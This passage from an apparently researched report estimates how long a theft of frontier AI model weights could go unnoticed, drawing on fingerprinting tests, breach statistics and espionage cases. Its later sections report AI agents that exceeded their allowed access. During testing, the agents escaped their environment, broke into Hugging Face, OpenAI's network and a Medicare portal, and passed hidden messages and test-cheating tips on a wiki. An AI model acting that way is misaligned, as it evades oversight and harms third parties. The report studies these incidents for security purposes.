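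Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high for a lab that screens the whole market. Suppose it applies Zhang and colleagues' test to 1,000 models, one of which is stolen. The test has an 88% chance of flagging the stolen model, but the lab should also expect about ten false alarms, so a flagged model has only about an 8% chance of being the stolen one. If other evidence had already put the chance that a model was stolen at 50%, the same result would raise it to 99%. These tests are therefore much better for checking a model the lab already suspects than for searching the market for a stolen one.

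### Telling a stolen copy from a distilled or similar model

A suspect model can resemble the original even if nobody copied the weights. Its developer may have distilled the original, or both developers may have used the same public data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with shared data can behave more alike than a model and one derived from it.

Several of the tests also give positive results for distilled models. Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related, so a positive result on their test cannot separate them from copies. Te Lintelo and colleagues' watermark was still detectable in 79–81% of cases after distillation. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) presents a fingerprint that passed 57 out of 57 tests and also carried over to distilled models, even when only 5% of the distillation data came from the relevant subject area. In the same experiments,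 five older schemes, including trigger phrases, failed on every distilled model. A correct reply to a trigger phrase therefore points towards copied weights rather than distillation.

| Test | What the owner needs | Does a distilled model match too? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in one layer (Brown and colleagues) | Weights | Not tested, but unlikely |
| Watermark in experts (te Lintelo and colleagues) | Published text | Usually |
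| Older trigger phrases (*The Shape of Ownership*) | Answers to prompts | No, in the schemes tested |
| Pairing of units (Zhu and colleagues) | Weights | No, if it had its own random start |
| Multiple-choice mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers to prompts | Yes, by design |

The weights are the best evidence of whether one model was copied from another. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and their tests correctly found no relationship between the two.

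But matching weights can have an innocent explanation too, because both developers may have started from the same public model. In that case, the lab would have to show that the suspect model also contains what the lab added later, such as a private watermark.

The lab can also search its customer logs for signs of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes a way to show that this has happened. If the suspect model closely matches a version the lab never offered to outsiders, distillation through the public service becomes an unlikely explanation.

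Convincing outsiders may be harder than convincing the lab. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. The analysis disappeared from its website, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Both models were public, whereas a lab with a secret model would also have to decide how much of its weights or training data to show. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only a part, such as the order in which the model saw Wikipedia articles.

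### Three leaks that became public

In October 2022, an intruder took source code and model weights from Anlatan, the company behind the story and image generator NovelAI, and copies spread online. Anlatan told its users within days that someone had broken into its code repositories. In a takedown notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, Anlatan wrote that it had "received information" about repositories offering unlawful access to its software, so outsiders seem to have helped it find copies. Anlatan did not say in the notice who first noticed the break-in. The company was still pursuing copies on 12 November, the date of a complaint to Google. The user ryuuusyutumodelleaked cited that complaint in *商用利用不可能 no commercial use?*, a discussion about a model suspected of containing the leaked weights.

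Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later a download link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Internet users noticed the leak at once. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended its decision to share the model with researchers. A user on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, later recalled that Meta spent the first weeks asking that site and GitHub to remove copies.

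The Mistral leak is the best documented case. An anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face around 28 January 2024 (Gao, 2024, *Where does Miqu come from?*), and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users who tested it found it surprisingly strong and began to suspect that it came from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January that it did. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and described the file as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model (VentureBeat, *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*).

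According to The Decoder, Mistral had built the model on Meta's openly released Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed the relationship from the weights, which shows that a match does not always mean theft from the older model's owner. Mensch's public response was mild. Hugging Face's *Arthur Mensch* profile shows that he opened a request titled "Might consider attribution" on the leaked model's page. In the discussion below the request, Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether compression had removed the watermark. Mensch did not say in his statement whether the watermark had identified the customer.

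Mistral confirmed the leak about three days after the upload, but the theft may have gone unnoticed for much longer, because the employee may have copied the file well before then. Someone published the files in all three cases, so these cases are poor evidence of how quickly a lab would recognise a stolen model that the thief kept private.

### A copy that stays secret

If a state runs a stolen model only on its own computers, the owner can't inspect the weights or query the model. States already have diplomatic reasons to keep a theft secret, and better recognition tests would give them another reason to hide the model.

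Tests that need only text give the lab a small chance of recognising a stolen model. If the state publishes propaganda or other text that the model wrote, the lab could check it for a watermark. But someone would first have to suspect the right text, and searching millions of documents with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce tens of thousands of false leads.

Otherwise, discovery depends on an intelligence service with access to the thief's programme, or on a defector from it. Either might bring out some of the weights, which would make a forensic watermark useful after all. In the design that Brown and colleagues tested, recovering the one marked layer would be enough to show when and where the thief obtained the copy.

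## Estimating how long a theft would go unnoticed

Too few thefts of model weights have become public for anyone to calculate an average delay before detection. The nearest substitutes are statistics on ordinary break-ins and a few industrial espionage cases with known dates.

The statistics mostly measure dwell time, which runs from an intruder's entry to the victim's discovery of the intrusion. For stolen weights, the more important measure is detection lag, the time from the theft until the victim discovers that something was taken. Either can be longer. If an intruder spends three months looking for the weights and the lab notices the theft a day after it happens, the dwell time is three months and the lag is one day. But a lab can also expel an intruder within a week and learn only a year later that the weights were stolen.

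### What the breach statistics show

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins for organisations that hire it. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*.

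Spies go unnoticed for much longer. The median was 122 days for both espionage groups and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Mandiant attributes most of the rise in the overall median to these two groups. Espionage groups rose from 8% of the attackers it tracked in 2024 to 16% in 2025, so the overall median could have risen even if no victim had become slower at noticing.

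Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives attackers lasting access, go unnoticed for even longer, with an average dwell time of 393 days. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers install it on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, the record of the break-in is usually gone. Other espionage poses the same problem, since at least half of the espionage cases in Mandiant's data lasted 122 days or more. Without those logs, a lab might know that someone had been in its network but be unable to tell whether they had taken the weights.

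The victim was the first to notice the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's cases, an outsider told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%, typically to demand money. Outsiders told the victim in 43% of cases in 2024, so victims seem to be getting better at noticing intrusions themselves. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock the victim's files and demand payment, the attacker announced the intrusion 44% of the time and an outsider reported it 15% of the time.

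Someone who steals weights for their own use has no reason to announce it. Excluding victims who heard from their attacker, 34 of 86 (40%) learned from an outsider. According to longform.social, victims took a median of 25 days to learn of cases that outsiders reported and nine days to learn of those they found themselves.

A lab may not be able to rely on outsiders to discover a theft as much as other breach victims can. Outsiders often learn of a breach because stolen data turns up for sale, or because the police seize a server that criminals used against many victims. If a state steals one model from one lab and keeps it, outsiders may not find out in either of these ways.

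IBM's yearly survey of data breaches gives a much higher figure. In the 2026 edition, organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, 247 days in total, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* notes that the total rose by 2.5% after falling for five years. Breaches of data kept in several places took the longest, at 256 days, and labs keep their weights in several places too.

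Much of the gap between 14 and 183 days may arise because Mandiant reports a median and IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases can raise a lot. For example, five intrusions that went unnoticed for 5, 10, 14, 100 and 786 days have a median of 14 days and a mean of 183.

The two companies also collect their data differently. Mandiant's comes from its own investigations of targeted attacks, so it leaves out victims who dealt with a break-in themselves or hired another firm. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, IBM's comes from a survey of 602 organisations that had a security incident between March 2025 and February 2026. Its accuracy depends on how much those organisations know about their own incidents. Neither dataset is a random sample of companies or of AI labs.

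Both companies sell security products and services, so they have some interest in figures that worry customers. For stolen weights, however, the more serious error is probably that the figures understate the delay.

### Why the true delay is longer

Dwell times are recorded only for intrusions that someone finds, so the reported median can understate the true one. Suppose intruders break into ten companies. Six find out, after 3, 8, 12, 16, 40 and 122 days, and four never do. A firm that investigates the six known cases will report a median of 14 days. The median for all ten is 81 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth shortest times, 40 and 122 days.

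Now suppose the two shortest cases were ransomware, which the companies noticed only because the criminals demanded money. Leaving these out gives a better comparison with a secret theft. Of the eight remaining intrusions, four were discovered, after 12, 16, 40 and 122 days, and the rest never will be. It therefore takes 122 days for half of the victims to find out, so the published median of 14 days would be badly misleading for anyone worried about spies.

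The example exaggerates the effect of ransomware. Ransomware accounted for only 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 (although 23% involved some form of extortion), so excluding it would probably not change the overall median much. Undiscovered intrusions matter more, but their number is unknown.

Their effect can be written as a formula:

P(found within t days) = f × F(t)

Here f is the share of intrusions that victims ever find, and F(t) is the share of those that they find within t days. Breach statistics describe only F. Mandiant's median for espionage is 122 days, so F(122 days) is one half. If victims ever find 90% of espionage intrusions, they find 45% within 122 days. If they ever find only 40%, they find 20% in that time, and the median detection time for all espionage intrusions has no finite value because most are never found.

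The statistics also lag behind new methods. If spies began using a better technique in 2025 and victims take three years to notice it, those intrusions will not appear in the figures until 2028. Until then, the published median may even fall as victims get faster at detecting older methods.

### Espionage cases with known dates

Individual cases show how victims discover thefts, which a median can't. Like the statistics, they include only thefts that came to light, and most of the known dates come from prosecutors or victims. Cases that end in a guilty plea often add little, because there is no trial where witnesses explain when the victim noticed. In a recent example, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*, a man working in Arizona admitted conspiring to steal chip design data and received a sentence of time served.

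The Canadian telecommunications company Nortel had intruders in its network for about four years before it noticed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that hackers, apparently based in China, had been using passwords stolen from seven senior managers since at least 2000. They took technical papers, research reports, business plans and emails. In 2004 an employee noticed that an executive's account had downloaded an odd set of documents, which the executive denied downloading. Nortel changed the passwords, but the hackers kept access for years. This account relies heavily on the former employee who led Nortel's investigation, and no court has tested it.

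**American Superconductor**, a US company, wrote control software for wind turbines, and the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel was its largest customer. According to the US Justice Department, an employee of its Austrian subsidiary copied the source code on Sinovel's behalf in March 2011. That June, American Superconductor's engineers were working on a Sinovel turbine in China when they noticed that it kept running after their trial software should have shut it down. They copied the turbine's software and found the stolen code in it. The theft had gone unnoticed for about three months. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018.

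American Superconductor noticed the theft because Sinovel put the stolen code into machines that American Superconductor's engineers serviced. A lab could notice a theft in a similar way if the thief offered the stolen model to the public, but not if the thief ran it only on private servers.

**Google.** The best documented case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on software for the company's AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until 2 May 2023. The files covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and a custom network card. They did not include model weights, as far as the charges show.

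Google had systems that should have helped detect the theft. It logged file transfers, including uploads to personal storage services, and software and analysts regularly searched its access records for suspicious activity. One alarm compared where an employee's badge opened a door with where that employee logged in. Ding avoided immediate detection by copying the text of documents into Apple Notes on a work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. Ding also had permission to read the originals, so opening them was not suspicious.

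On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed, and by 8 December an investigator had questioned Ding, who claimed to have kept the files as evidence of work done at Google. Ding signed a statement that all copies were gone and did not mention the earlier uploads.

Three weeks later, Google still didn't know about Ding's uploads from 2022 and 2023. Ding resigned on 26 December. On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding was chief executive of a Chinese start-up and had presented it to investors in Beijing the month before. Google then searched Ding's past network activity and found the uploads. Investigators also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China.

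For the first and larger set of files, the detection lag was therefore 587 days (about 19 months) from the first upload and 241 days from the last. For the December 2023 upload, it was at most six days. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is right that Google detected and reported the theft, but for the first set, news of Ding's presentation to investors prompted the search.

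Google could find the old uploads because it still had the records. If it had deleted its logs after 90 days, the records of every upload to the first account would have been gone by August 2023. The December alarm might have led to the same discovery three weeks earlier if Google had checked the rest of Ding's history then. The delay almost gave Ding time to leave the country. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

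Measuring the loss took longer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) cited more than 500 confidential files in Ding's first account, and a new indictment eleven months later cited more than 1,000.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) calls this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two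 years of supervised release, almost $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

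In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets about the most advanced production process of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. They said a former TSMC engineer, who had moved to a supplier, repeatedly asked former colleagues for information between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. The colleagues photographed confidential material. TSMC said it had noticed unauthorised activity during routine monitoring. The earliest theft could have gone unnoticed for as long as two years, and the latest for much less time.

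| Victim | First copying | Discovery | Lag | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel | 2000 or earlier | 2004 | 4 years or more | Odd downloads from an executive's account |
| American Superconductor | March 2011 | June 2011 | 3 months | Stolen code in a customer's turbine |
| Google, first uploads | May 2022 | December 2023 | 19 months | News of the thief's start-up |
| Google, last upload | December 2023 | December 2023 | 6 days at most | Google's monitoring |
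| TSMC | 2023 at the earliest | 2025 | Up to 2 years | TSMC's monitoring |

Five thefts are too few for a meaningful average, but in the three with long or possibly long delays, the thieves had valid passwords or permission to see the material. No victim in these cases discovered the theft by noticing that the material was missing.

### How weights differ from documents

Weights should be easier to protect than chip designs, mainly because they are much larger. Ding's PDF files probably totaled a few gigabytes at most, and nobody can photograph a whole frontier model from a screen or paste it into a notes app.

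Weights also have far fewer legitimate readers than documents, which makes an unusual read easier to spot. Thousands of engineers may need to read a design document, and each reads it in a different way.

Insiders with permission to read the weights remain a problem. Ding's case is discouraging because Google has one of the world's largest security teams and bought the security firm Mandiant months after his uploads began, yet it missed almost a year of uploads before quickly detecting the final one.

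A thief of weights also needs to succeed only once. Ding uploaded files for almost a year, and each upload was another chance for Google to notice, whereas someone who copies a finished model in one night gives the lab one chance. A state that wants every new model has to steal repeatedly, which gives the lab more chances. If the lab has a 30% chance of noticing each theft, independently of the others, it has a 76% chance of noticing at least one of four (1 − 0.7⁴), though it may already have lost three models by then.

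A lab probably becomes much less likely to discover a theft once the copying ends, because its alarms then have no activity to detect. Google found one set of Ding's uploads within six days but the other only after 19 months. A lab that does not notice a theft of weights within the first few weeks may therefore not notice for a year or more, so a single average such as "four months" would describe few real cases.

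### A range for each type of thief

These estimates are for how long a theft would go unnoticed at a well-defended frontier lab, counted from the end of the copying. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and others could reasonably choose different numbers.

| Thief | Likely lag if the lab finds out | Chance the lab still doesn't know after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Activist who publishes the weights, or criminal who demands money | Days to weeks | Under 5% |
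| Criminal who sells the weights quietly | Weeks to 6 months | 10–30% |
| Insider working for personal gain or for a rival | Days to 2 years | 30–60% |
| State hackers from outside | 4 months to 4 years | 50–80% |
| Insider working for a state | 1 year or more | 60–90% |

The estimate in the first row is the most certain, because the thief reveals the theft. The main exception is an activist who waits a long time before publishing.

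For criminals who sell quietly, Mandiant's overall median of 14 days is a starting point. The estimate should be higher, because the median includes intrusions that the attacker announced and excludes those nobody found. But sellers have to tell potential buyers what they have, and some of those buyers may be police officers or security researchers.

The estimated 30–60% chance that an insider's theft would stay hidden for a year is based mostly on the cases at American Superconductor, Google and TSMC. All the known lags between the end of the copying and its discovery in these cases were under a year, and even Ding's first set of uploads came to light after eight months. Those lags alone would suggest a low chance. The estimate is much higher because the cases include only insiders who were caught, and Google might have taken far longer to discover the theft if Ding had stayed away from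 investor events. The range also takes into account the size of the weights, which lowers the chance.

The range for state hackers can be calculated, although one of the inputs is a guess. If victims had the same chance of finding an intruder on every day, a median of 122 days would mean that they find 87% of the cases they ever find within a year. The BRICKSTORM cases suggest that some intrusions last much longer than this pattern would predict, so 75% is a more cautious figure. The guess is f, the share of state thefts that a lab would ever find:

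| Share ever found (f) | Found within a year (f × 75%) | Still unnoticed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 53% | 47% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 30% | 23% | 77% |

The calculation treats dwell time as the detection lag. This overstates the lag if a hacker spends months in the network before copying the weights. It understates the lag if the hacker leaves soon after the theft, because the lab then has no active intruder to find.

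The last row of the main table, which covers an insider working for a state, has the weakest basis. Such an insider has legitimate access and professional help with hiding the theft. Ding's case can't strengthen that basis, because the judge found no evidence at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

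The most useful new evidence would be a better estimate of f. Labs could get one by staging thefts without warning their security teams and counting how many the teams find, and how quickly. They would need a fair number of attempts, because if a team missed five of ten staged thefts, its true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, with 95% confidence. The result would also apply only to thieves who work like the testers, and a state's best operators may know methods that the testers don't.

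## Checking what AI labs did in past incidents

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed that someone stole the weights of an unreleased model from its systems. The closest case is still the Mistral leak of January 2024, but that was an old model that Mistral had already shared with a customer. This conclusion is somewhat tentative, since a confirmation could be in a court filing that no newspaper reported. Thefts could also have happened without being publicly confirmed.

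The best remaining evidence is how labs behaved in other incidents. An outsider broke into one lab's internal forum, another lab published its own code by mistake, and in several cases a lab's AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) got into other organisations' systems. No lab has said it lost weights in any of these incidents, but the incidents indicate how quickly labs notice problems and whom they tell.

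### OpenAI's forum breach in 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technology, and took details of its design. Of the known incidents at AI labs, this one most resembles an outsider's theft of algorithmic secrets. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

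OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the FBI or the public. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, a summary of the Times article, the executives saw no need for a public statement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the breach a national security threat, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

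About 15 months passed between the staff meeting and the article. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the breach, because the United States had no law on incidents at frontier developers in 2023 and most breach laws protect personal data.

There is no public record of who first noticed the hacker, or when. But OpenAI evidently detected the breach, worked out roughly what the hacker had taken and informed its leaders. The only step it did not take was disclosing the breach. It based that decision partly on a judgement about who the hacker was. Victims often get this wrong, and OpenAI did not ask the FBI, which might have been able to check.

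### Three discoveries by outsiders at Anthropic

Anthropic had three embarrassing exposures within four weeks in spring 2026, and outsiders revealed all three. On 26 March, Fortune reported that unpublished drafts, including one about the unreleased Mythos model, were publicly accessible in a store of website material. Anthropic closed access after Fortune contacted it.

On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public release of the software. An outside researcher posted about it the same day, and Anthropic confirmed the mistake that day, blaming human error in packaging the release and stressing that it contained no customer data or passwords. Anthropic then asked GitHub to remove copies, but the roughly half a million lines of code had already spread widely. No law seems to have required Anthropic to report the leak. The code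 contained unpublished know-how about building a product around a model, but it was not part of the model itself.

The third case involved Mythos itself, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group had been using the model without permission since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They got in through an outside contractor's environment. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had reached its own systems. Again, Anthropic probably had no duty to report, because nobody had copied the weights and no one is known to have been harmed.

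For two weeks, people outside the approved group sent prompts to one of the most closely guarded models in the world, though they did not copy its weights. Their prompts had to pass through servers running the model, which should make such use easier to notice than a thief running stolen weights on their own computers. Anthropic has not said whether it knew before Bloomberg asked. If it did not, the case is a bad sign for detecting unauthorised access through contractors, who may also be a route to the weights.

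### OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nobody had told them to. Both companies have published detailed accounts, so this incident is the clearest evidence of how quickly a lab notices an intruder in its own network.

The accounts differ on when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) gives the date as 9 July, based on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees. OpenAI's timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places the agents in an application on another cloud platform that day, and dates their first commands on Hugging Face's servers to 11 July.

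Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, early in the week after Saturday 11 July. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had told law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose agents were involved. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI was slower. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity with credentials inside OpenAI's own network. Investigators connected this with the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. That was ten days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers,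 a delay also reported in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026). Nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened, and it disclosed the incident a day after finding out.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, relays an account that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI had heard about it. These accounts are compatible, because the internal alert that started OpenAI's investigation came three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. Without the disclosure, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out where its agents had been.

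#### Signs that OpenAI had since May

OpenAI had evidence of a problem before July. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents in an internal service that stores software packages, and by 26 May agents had used the same service to reach the internet. OpenAI had not intended to allow either, and an internal team saw both kinds of activity in late May.

A monitoring tool flagged the agents again on 27 June, but OpenAI let the test continue, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, removed the exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed testing. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

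So OpenAI had a first sign about eight weeks before it disclosed anything, and the problem was mainly a failure to escalate. One team had seen the agents communicating and using the internet, while another treated the crash as a narrower technical fault. A theft could go unrecognised in the same way if the person who sees an odd transfer does not know that a colleague has seen an odd login. OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Under its new rules, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work should pause automatically if nobody resolves it.

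The period most relevant to a theft of weights may be 13 to 19 July, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. They gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached secrets stored in the cloud. A human intruder with that access might well have looked for weights. OpenAI lists customer data, product functionality and availability as unaffected, but doesn't mention weights. That omission isn't evidence that the agents reached them, but the company has also promised to control access to weights more tightly in response to the incident and to the abilities of its next model.

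#### Whom OpenAI told

In early July, OpenAI told the maker of the package service about a security flaw. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. In an update on 28 July, it said the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the owners of affected services directly.

It is unclear whether OpenAI told the US government about the matter at the time. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had done so.

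The law probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone in the United States. In August, a California official told a hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" of the state's frontier AI law, Mission Local reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July. It said the incident might fall under a category for models that deceive their developer, but that category also requires an increase in catastrophic risk, which would be hard to show.

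The dates of OpenAI's internal discoveries come mostly from OpenAI, and outsiders have not yet verified them. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour, but the period they studied ended on 13 July, six days before the decisive alert. The two organisations also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. More independent evidence may emerge, since California's attorney general has opened an investigation, Alabama's has issued a subpoena, and 15 state attorneys general have asked the company for more details.

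#### How far the case resembles a theft

The agents did much of what a thief would do, using other people's credentials, moving from system to system and working inside OpenAI's network for days. But they were far more conspicuous than a careful thief would be. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of their actions, and they caused an outage at OpenAI. If a lab needs weeks to understand activity this conspicuous, it could take much longer to notice a state's best hackers.

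In other ways, this incident was probably harder to detect than a theft of weights would be. OpenAI had instructed the agents to practise hacking and had switched off some safeguards for the test, so their hostile behaviour looked less unusual than an outsider's would. Research environments may also be monitored less closely than stored weights. I think the noise matters more, but this is a judgement about one incident at one company.

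A lab is less likely to disclose a theft of its weights than an incident like this one. The agents harmed another company, which noticed, went to the police and published its findings. When someone steals weights, the victim is the lab, and there may be no outsider who can publish first.

### Two incidents that OpenAI reported late

OpenAI was slower to speak about two other incidents from the same months. In one, its agents spent roughly two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, as a message board for tips on cheating in tests. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective later linked the edits to OpenAI. About half of the accounts had some form of "OpenAI" in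 their names.

Seetharaman and Satter made this public on 4 September in a Reuters exclusive, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the incident quiet. Unnamed employees said executives pressured them not to talk, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company confirmed the incident only after the story came out, and did not say when it learned of it. The Nightingale researchers found that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses viewed the wiki. If these visitors were employees who then shut the agents down, OpenAI knew by the time the edits ended.

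The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report, but would not say when the report had arrived. EU law may have required the report, whereas California's law did not cover the incident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer.

The other incident involved Services Australia, which runs Australia's Medicare health insurance. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. The Australian government made the incident public about two weeks later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said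 the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest there were delays on the Australian side too.

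We don't know how the 84 days divide between finding the problem and reporting it. By 28 July, OpenAI was reviewing its agents' other activity and notifying the services they had used, but it didn't notify Services Australia for another 44 days. Either the review took that long to find the intrusion into the portal, which suggests that searching old records is slow even when a lab knows what to look for, or OpenAI found it earlier and waited. The agency also seems not to have noticed the intrusion on its own, so it depended on OpenAI to report it.

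### What labs have reported without being forced to

Labs have been much more willing to talk about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft* reports that they used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Google published a report on attempts to extract its models' abilities, and attributed those attempts to companies and researchers around the world. OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a US House committee in the same month. No known law required these disclosures.

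Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September the labs were also warning the authorities about more sophisticated distillation campaigns. According to eSecurity Planet, US security agencies issued a warning about six Chinese firms that month, which covered campaigns against models from four competing developers (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok).

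These cases do show some skill at detection. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for heavy use by a real customer, so the company had to find the links between accounts. It said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. But Anthropic could search its own customer records for those links, and such records would not help it find someone who had copied weights. Even distillers can go undetected in those records if they buy other people's conversations with a model, a method Martindale describes as harder to stop.

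Distillation is also easier to disclose than a theft of weights, because a lab that reports it is accusing a competitor of cheating and does not have to admit that anyone broke into its systems. These reports are therefore weak evidence that a lab would disclose a theft.

A better precedent is OpenAI's statement about an attack through TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building websites. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, OpenAI said publicly that the attack had reached two employees' devices, and that it had isolated them, replaced credentials and hired an outside forensics firm. It also said that the attackers had not breached customer data, which made the incident easier to disclose than a theft of weights would be. Still, OpenAI did volunteer that outsiders had got into its equipment.

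OpenAI has also begun to publish incidents involving its own agents. After the wiki story, it said the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases and promised a framework within weeks. Fortune reported that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. No law is known to have required this much disclosure. However, the public learned of many cases months after they happened, and OpenAI published the list only after reporters had exposed a case it had kept quiet. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

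A lab's first account may not be complete. OpenAI and Anthropic both later admitted that their agents had done more than the labs first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Prosecutors' count of the files that Linwei Ding took from Google also grew. We should probably expect a lab that announces a theft within days to correct the details later.

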